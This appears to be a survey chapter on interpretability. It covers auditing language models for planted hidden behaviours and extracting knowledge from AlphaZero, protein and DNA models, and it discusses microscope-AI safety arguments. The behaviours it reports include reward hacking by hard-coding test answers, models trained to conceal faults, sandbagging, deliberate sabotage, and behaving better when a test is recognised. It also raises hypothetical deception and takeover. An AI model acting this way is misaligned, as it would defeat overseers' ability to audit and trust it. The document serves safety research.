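A single planted fault may happen to suit one tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. Each model learned one behaviour, either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The researchers then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The four combinations of training for each behaviour gave 56 models.

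An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | No | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model's answer must continue | No | 51.6% |
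| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The techniques' lead over methods that examine the model's internals therefore depends partly on how well the researchers built them into tools.

The internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On these models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone, but the best external tool reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the internal tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Pushing activations towards honesty was harmful overall because models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

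Agents also failed to use good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming questions. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. Autoencoder features were more helpful for detecting opposition to AI regulation. The agent detected it in 8 of 16 attempts with these features, compared with 1 using chat alone and 15 using each of two external tools.

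### Telling faulty models from sound ones

AuditBench agents know that every model has a fault, but a real auditor has to decide whether there is one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could make that decision for five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and left two benign. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

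The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged sabotage in the individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Bowman relied on the models' behaviour rather than their internals.

Investigators did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where some models concealed what they could do by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, altered five models so that some sandbagged under certain conditions. Another team could not reliably distinguish these from the benign models. Some sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that methods based on behaviour failed. Linear probes on the activations were more promising but also unreliable.

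### When a model recognises the test

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand which faults, if any, the model has, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the best-known case. It at first had a misalignment rate of 0 per cent in tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

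Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, includes experiments on suppressing this recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article, reports that researchers found features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training. These features became active when the model read a series of emails meant to lure it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed the features with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of activations while the model runs. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Its misalignment rate rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

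The researchers could discover that the first result was too good without understanding the whole model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used the case to argue for more practical research. But the rate in real use may not be 8 per cent. Features for suspicious content may also help a model avoid being tricked, so suppressing them could have made it less careful as well as less aware of the test. The experiment also covered only the features that the researchers had found.

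A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by converting its activations at 50 random points in each response into text descriptions. They counted a response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as test-aware, and both were about designing tests. When the researchers made test questions more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell. The method missed some cases. In a blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

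In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. Anthropic's June report on Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

The newest figures are from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the conversations from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of conversations scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus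 5. Cheema objects that the card contains little information on whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

### Faults nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Some planted faults are also easier to find than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditing agent found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. When the agent had no tools for inspecting the models' internals, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily each model put its bias into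 words. A fault that the model never puts into words would presumably be harder to find.

The success rate determines how much reassurance a clean audit provides. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and their audit catches 58 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 22 per cent, the average for the hardest group of AuditBench models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for faults that arise naturally, and cryptographic results show that investigators could not feasibly find some deliberately hidden faults.

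In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error because of misleading parameter names, so renaming the parameters should have prevented it. Other agents then tried to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some could use one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games.

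None of the tools improved on reading the conversation. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the conversation already showed, but almost never stated that one had caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues say the tools may do better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They advise that, until someone shows this, researchers treat causal claims based on the tools as suggestive and check them by experiment. The suppression test on Sonnet 4.5 was this kind of experiment, because researchers changed the activations and measured what the model did.

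Internal tools have helped to explain at least one natural fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the model's activations into text and found that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led them to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. They knew where to look because they had already seen the strange replies.

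## Extracting knowledge from a model

Most attempts at microscope AI, in which people look inside a model for knowledge instead of faults, follow at least part of the same procedure:

1. Choose a model that predicts something better than people can.
2. Find a concept that the model uses to make its predictions.
3. Check that people do not already have the concept.
4. Put the concept in a form that a person can learn, such as a rule, a formula or a set of examples.
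5. Test it against the world, with new data or an experiment.

If people already have the concept, the result is a rediscovery, which shows that the method can find real concepts but adds no new knowledge. The final test is necessary because a model can be wrong, or right for a reason that holds only in its training data.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits the procedure because people have recorded their ideas about the game for centuries and programs now play far better than people. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores where the moves lead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations after training. The network had rediscovered these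 concepts, and the researchers had mostly looked for ones that people could already name.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and used a weighted sum of those activations to score each position for that concept.

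The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Choosing between the moves in these positions probably requires something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers computed a direction that gives the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. Suppose a layer has three activations. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1, 2) after one move and (5, 1, 4) after the next, and along a worse line they are (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 4). The direction (1, 0, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred line scores of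 3 and 5 and the worse line scores of 1 and 2. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) don't qualify because neither scores the preferred line higher at both steps. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the preferred line has to score lower.

This method does not require anyone to specify the concept in advance. But it assumes that the network stores concepts as directions, so it would miss any stored in another way.

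Schut and colleagues searched two late layers of the network, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). On the board itself, the grandmasters' positions were very slightly more varied by the same measure, so greater variety on the board does not explain the difference.

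### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions were not useful. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied only to the position they came from. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another AI player. This "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

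As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers, and improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student trained on a concept reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

The researchers then checked whether each concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild its direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

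The novelty filter compares concepts with human games, which are an imperfect record of what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea is related to an old one.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred, and finally solved four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. They divided the puzzles at random between the first and last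 rounds.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

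| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Schut and colleagues print the last score as 7 out of 15, but they report a gain of 6 percentage points for it, which fits 7 out of 16. If the score was 7 out of 16, the group improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52, or from 25 to 46 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

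The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. However, the numbers of concepts with a gain, no change and a loss imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when calculated across the 13 concepts. The average gain is still more than twice that, so it is probably not luck, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

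Results for single concepts are much weaker evidence. A player who learned nothing and had a 50 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would still score higher on four new puzzles than on an earlier four about 36 per cent of the time.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no control group, so it can show that the grandmasters improved but not why. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned more generally that these puzzles reward slow and strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second explanation but think it is less likely because grandmasters routinely look for such moves.

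A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before trying the same final puzzles. If its scores had risen as much, the particular concepts would not have been responsible for the improvement. The concept puzzles may partly have been good general lessons, since AI students that trained on them also improved more on random positions than those that trained on random positions.

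In this study, a grandmaster's answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its moves are good evidence of sound play, but the study did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

It is also hard to say how new the concepts were. One grandmaster called a move "something new", and others described ideas as clever or unnatural. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of the bishop plan were already known, but that combining them in those positions was surprising. The study is therefore better evidence of new combinations of known ideas than of entirely new ideas. It does carry out the whole procedure on a small scale, through to a test on unseen puzzles.

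### Features in protein models

Biologists have more to gain than chess players from learning new concepts from a model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as an ordinary language model predicts words. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the hope for such models as "studying the model to study the biology".

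Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They compared the resulting features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have labelled the known parts of proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. The gap is smaller as a share, about 24 per cent of features compared with 14 per cent of neurons, because each layer has 320 neurons and its autoencoder has 10,420 features.

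A match required an F1 score above 0.5. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a feature activates on most examples of a concept and on little else. Simon and Zou adjusted it because many features are narrower than the concepts. For example, one feature activates on just two amino acids in a part of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. It activated only inside that part but covered only 1.1 per cent of its amino acids, which would give an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted each enzyme part as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. The adjustment is reasonable, but it also makes a match easier to get.

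All these matches are rediscoveries, because the method compares features with what biologists have already written down. But they show that the model learned the concepts from sequences alone. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model, no feature matched a biological concept.

Anything new would be among the features without a match, more than 80 per cent of the total. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features from examples of the proteins that activate them. They also propose using features to fill gaps in the database. If a feature activates on nearly every protein with a known binding site, and also on one with no such site listed, that protein's entry may be incomplete. These are suggestions for biologists to check, and Simon and Zou support them with only computational evidence.

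*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with existing experiments in which biologists changed proteins one amino acid at a time and measured how well each altered protein worked. When a change silenced a feature for a known concept at more positions, the protein had lost more function. The features were trained without the experimental results, so this is independent evidence that they track something real. Biologists already knew the concepts, such as the site where a protein binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP.

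### A virus detector in a DNA model

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes similar work on DNA. Evo 2 is a model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained to predict the next letter of DNA from organisms of every major kind. The team, which included researchers at Goodfire, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers and found features for gene boundaries, sites where proteins attach to DNA, and the shapes of the proteins that genes encode.

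The researchers used several of the features to mark the coding and non-coding parts of genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. This shows that the features work on an unfamiliar genome, although the biology they pick out is standard.

The most interesting feature activates on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also activates on short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in a particular part of their genome to defend against infection. When the researchers replaced these pieces with scrambled DNA, the feature still activated. They concluded that the model had learned to associate this part of the genome with viruses instead of memorising viral sequences. The test also showed a limitation, because the feature can activate on DNA that doesn't come from a virus.

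The feature activated in some regions where a standard prophage detector had found nothing, and some of these regions contained genes typical of prophages. Brixi and colleagues suggested that such features could help people discover unknown biology.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.64, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations 0.68, and the best conventional tool about 0.79. The independent data therefore only partly confirmed the feature, and biologists who just want to find prophages would do better with existing software.

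In the same study, at least two of the 17 or more classifiers built on DNA models flagged each of 305 regions that the reference data did not list as prophages. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues checked these apparent discoveries by examining the genes in each region by hand. They judged 22 regions to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest were other kinds of mobile DNA or showed only weak signs of a virus.

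### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Among biological studies, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) comes closest to completing the procedure. It concerns a blood test and examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from Goodfire's partner Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Some of its training data came from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments that circulate in blood.

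Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to tell from a blood sample whether a person had Alzheimer's disease. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The two groups were well matched for age and sex.

Goodfire first used linear probes to show that the activations contained information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis, to find out which information the classifier used. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

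Goodfire then turned the finding into a rule that does not need Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With only 81 people, many of these would appear to predict the disease by chance. Goodfire therefore selected measures separately on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the 11 it selected at least 90 times. A simple formula combines them into one score.

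Goodfire tested the formula on 25 people from a different study, and did the same with formulas based on the signals that earlier researchers had reported.

| Information in the formula | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

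AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, for example, there would be 156 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the formula ranked about 122 of them correctly. The interval for fragment length lies just above 0.5, so there is probably a signal, but it overlaps the other intervals too much to show that fragment length is the better predictor.

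Researchers already study fragment length to detect cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. In *Life Sciences*, the company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. That is a strong claim for a result from 106 people. The finding has some support from independent data but none from laboratory experiments. Goodfire said that tests on larger groups were under way.

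None of these studies required complete understanding of the model. Goodfire worked with nine features from the last layer of Pleiades and did not explain how the earlier layers computed them. Schut and colleagues searched two layers of AlphaZero, and Brixi and colleagues took their main features from one layer of Evo 2. They could leave the rest unexplained because a claim about blood or bacteria is judged by evidence from blood or bacteria. An unexplained part of Pleiades could contain other discoveries, but it does not affect how well fragment length predicts Alzheimer's.

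### Quirks of the data

A model learns whatever helps it predict, including patterns created by how people collected the data. Goodfire says it cannot tell whether fragment length reflects Alzheimer's itself or something that merely accompanies it. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, and DNA broke up in storage, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without revealing anything about the disease.

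Goodfire's tests make some explanations of this kind less likely. The 25 people came from a study that diagnosed patients differently and may have collected and sequenced samples differently, so a quirk of the Oxford study alone should not have affected their results. The formula also did no better than guessing at identifying people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is evidence against it detecting brain disease in general. A bias common to both Alzheimer's studies could still have produced the result.

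A feature can also reflect the data without the model having learned anything. When Simon and Zou shuffled a model's weights, the autoencoder found hundreds of features that closely matched single types of amino acid. The amino acids were in the input, and even a network with shuffled weights passes some of that information on. Without this control, a researcher might mistake information from the input for knowledge the model had learned.

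### Concepts without a human equivalent

A model may use a real and useful concept that people cannot grasp, as Olah's hypothesised curve predicts for the most capable systems. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations".

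A simpler explanation is that layers near the output have to produce a move, and may discard information about the centre once earlier layers have used it. So failing to find human concepts in a layer does not show that it contains better ones.

Schut and colleagues taught with examples instead of words. This let the grandmasters learn a concept that nobody could name, but it left the researchers unsure what they had taught. They described the bishop plan as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but warned that this description might not capture it fully. They noted that any description in words will resemble ideas that already have words. They also measured how the new concept related to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links describe it only in terms of concepts people already had.

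### Stories that fit too easily

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion parameters. AI agents based on GPT-5 wrote a biological description of every feature, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 for the chemical activity of enzymes. These descriptions do not show that every feature has a clear meaning, because people and language models can find a plausible meaning for almost any list of examples.

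Bad descriptions are harder to notice in biology than in ordinary text because, as Goodfire points out, nobody can glance at a DNA sequence and see what it means. A reader would see at once that "recipes" is the wrong label for a list of football reports, but few people could spot a wrong label on a list of proteins.

One safeguard is to test each description by what it predicts. Simon and Zou had a model predict how strongly each feature would activate on proteins Claude had not yet seen, using Claude's descriptions and the proteins' database entries. The median correlation with the real activations was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, similarly turns each proposed label into a testable prediction. It also introduces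 a way to screen features before describing them, which makes the search about 4.4 times more efficient per interpretable feature found but misses almost half of the interpretable features.

Such tests show whether a description fits the feature, but finding out whether the feature reflects real biology may take laboratory experiments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* concerns nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are more useful if they survive heat. The features linked to stability included known factors, such as certain chemical bonds within the protein, and some amino acids that nobody had previously connected with stability. Experts interpreted the features by hand, so they could have read too much into them. Biologists could test the new candidates directly by making nanobodies with and without those amino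 acids and measuring the temperature at which each one unfolds.

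## Using a model for insight instead of action

The chess and biology studies extracted knowledge from narrow models that posed no danger. As a safety proposal, microscope AI is more ambitious, because developers would study powerful predictive models instead of building powerful agents. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes two steps:

1. Train a model to predict the data that people want to understand. Meanwhile, use interpretability tools to check that the model is not performing optimisation, which here means searching for the best way to achieve some goal.
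2. Use the tools to find out what the model has learned, and let people make decisions with that knowledge.

### Microscopes, tools, oracles and agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, discusses two earlier and less radical proposals for avoiding agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action scores best by some measure, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries out the action. A driver who dislikes a route on Google Maps can choose another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the second proposal, oracles, which only answer questions.

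A microscope differs from both because its value comes from the knowledge inside it rather than its output. The table adds some invented uses to the Google Translate example from *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

| System | What people get from a translation model | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A translation of a letter | The person who asked for it |
| Oracle | An answer to a question, such as whether the letter sounds rude | The person who asked |
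| Agent | A letter translated, sent and followed up | The system |
| Microscope | The rules of politeness that the model learned from millions of letters | Anyone who has learned the rules |

People who use a tool AI or an oracle AI have to trust or check each answer. Once they have learned a rule from a microscope AI, they can test it and apply it without the model.

### Hubinger's four criteria

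Hubinger judged each of the 11 proposals by two criteria for safety and two for competitiveness.

Outer alignment asks whether people would like the result if a model perfectly achieved its training goal. Hubinger thought prediction, as a training goal, would probably fail this test in theory. He relied on an argument by Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, about an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict accurately until people relied on them and then give false predictions to serve their own ends. Hubinger did not think this ruled out microscope AI, because no computer could run the ideal predictor and practical approximations might not have the problem.

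Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger gave the example of a model that learns to solve mazes. It might learn rules of thumb for turning left or right, or it might learn to search through paths for the best one. A model that searches has a goal of its own, which may not be the intended one. For example, if every exit in the training mazes were green, a model that searched for green objects would do perfectly in training and fail in a maze with a green wall.

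Most of the proposals are meant to ensure that any such search has the right goal. Microscope AI is meant to involve no search at all, which would avoid many of the worst problems. But Hubinger doubted that prediction and optimisation can always be separated. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, a model may have to work out which moves are good. Developers would also have to detect any optimisation before the model became able to hide it.

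This check has to cover the whole network, even though people can find a useful concept in a small part of it. Microscope AI therefore still requires people to rule out hidden behaviour.

A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. In 2020 Hubinger was optimistic about training predictors, given the success of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but did not know how many resources it would take to extract their knowledge. A full extraction could take more resources than the training itself, as Templeton and colleagues later expected for Claude 3 Sonnet.

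Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want from advanced AI. Hubinger called this "perhaps the biggest question mark" for microscopes. Better human understanding would not control a robot's hand or run a factory that needs split-second responses. It would also be little use for small decisions that are not worth paying a person to make.

Hubinger thought microscopes could compete where people make a few important decisions, as chief executives do. Keeping a person involved would then be a relatively small disadvantage, and others might prefer to negotiate with a human. He also suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that people could use what they learned from a microscope to build a second, safer AI system. Microscopes could then be valuable even if agents eventually did most of the work.

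### Outputs chosen without regard to their effects

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes based his argument for the safety of predictors on how they choose their outputs. In a discussion of his 2019 post *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, he wrote that a system is a goal-seeking agent if it chooses its outputs partly for their expected effects. A system that ignores those effects has no reason to manipulate anyone. Hubinger hoped other kinds of AI would have the same property, which he called myopia.

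Byrnes's post explains how even a predictor might lose this property. Suppose researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever material it names. Its answers now affect what it has to predict next. The model is about to answer "pyrite", but assigns a low probability to articles about pyrite coming next. If it predicts that its answer will lead to such articles, it should raise that probability. If it instead lowers the probability that "pyrite" is the answer, it has changed its answer because of the consequences.

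A commenter replied that ordinary training discourages this. Training adjusts the model towards predicting the word that came next, so it penalises a worse guess now even if that guess would make later text easier to predict. Byrnes agreed that training would not reward manipulation directly, but he thought manipulation could still arise from habits that usually improve predictions, such as guessing what kind of passage is coming.

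In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes suggested three precautions, one of which is to train on data that already exist. When a language model predicts the next word of an old document, nothing it does can change that word, so training cannot reward a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Another precaution is to train with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation follows only the intended calculation, so if a model happened to improve its score by corrupting the computer's memory, backpropagation would not reinforce that behaviour, whereas trial and error would.

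The last precaution is to keep people's use of the predictions from affecting what the model learns. Suppose investors secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices while it is still learning. When it predicts a rise, they buy and push the price up, but when it predicts a fall, they do nothing. The forecasts of rises therefore come true more often, and the model gradually stops forecasting falls. One of Byrnes's solutions is to turn off learning permanently before anyone studies the model, but the model then has no information about later events.

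### The disagreement over planning

Unlike Hubinger, Byrnes was willing to allow some optimisation in a predictor. He expected good predictors to search, for example by comparing several ways of processing a passage before guessing the next word. If the search used a poor criterion, the model would make poor predictions but would not hurt anyone.

Byrnes thought the danger starts when a step in the calculation happens because of its expected effects on the outside world. A harmless step would happen for the same reasons even if the computer were sealed in a bunker at the bottom of the ocean. He guessed that training on existing data would not produce dangerous steps, because a little planning about the real world would not improve the model's score.

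Hubinger objected in the comments that training can produce a behaviour without rewarding it. He argued that training might produce a model that plans and deceives because that is the simplest model that predicts well. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should predict existing text just as well and be even simpler. But he acknowledged that a model that can represent the world and search among strategies might also be able to plan without added complexity. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his objection.

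Neither had experimental evidence on this point, and Byrnes described his view of what training would produce as a low-confidence hunch. Hubinger has since said that he thinks deception is unlikely, though not impossible, in a model trained only to predict, and that he worries more about later stages of training. Companies usually train their language models further, to follow instructions and complete tasks, and the argument that predictors are safe does not cover a model after that training.

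### A planner inside the predictor

A predictor may also contain a planner because it was trained on data about people who plan. Gwern had thought the danger of planners inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of an agent. To continue a story about a fraudster, a model needs some representation of how fraudsters plan. That does not give the model a fraudster's goals, but anyone who runs the model and acts on its outputs can use that planning, so there is less risk in only studying the model's internals.

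Byrnes described a stranger case that could arise while the model is still running. A model might predict the behaviour of someone who believes that the world is a simulation and tries to take over the computer running it. While working out what this person would do, the model might carry out the attack. Byrnes was mildly optimistic because the predictor he had in mind was part of a larger AI system that could learn to avoid such predictions, but a microscope on its own would not have that protection.

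*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can lead to an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. This applies less directly to a microscope because nobody asks it for a plan. But people who learn a lot from a microscope could decide for themselves that an agent would make better use of that knowledge.

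### When the contents mislead

If a model became deceptive, it might disguise its internals as well as its outputs. Byrnes half-joked about training a predictor on an encrypted computer in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging the computer out to inspect it. He wrote that even then, the system might have left something on its hard drive to manipulate the people who read it.

What a model has learned can also be wrong without any deception. A model that predicts text learns what people write, including their common mistakes. Readers can guard against this by testing what they learn on new data, as Goodfire did with patients from another study. Such tests are harder for the decisions where Hubinger thought microscopes would be most competitive. For example, a chief executive who learns from a model that a merger is likely to succeed cannot run trial mergers first to check.

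Readers of a large network may also need another AI system to summarise its contents. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a suggestion might omit a drawback that matters to people. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. People who read a microscope through an AI summary would again depend on a tool's output.

### The case for agents

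Gwern gives two reasons why agents are likely to displace tools, and both also apply to microscopes. The economic reason is that people slow the system down. If a person takes up half the time of a financial trade and a program takes up the other half, even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of trading, while replacing the person could increase it much more. A microscope would be slower still, because someone has to learn from it before acting.

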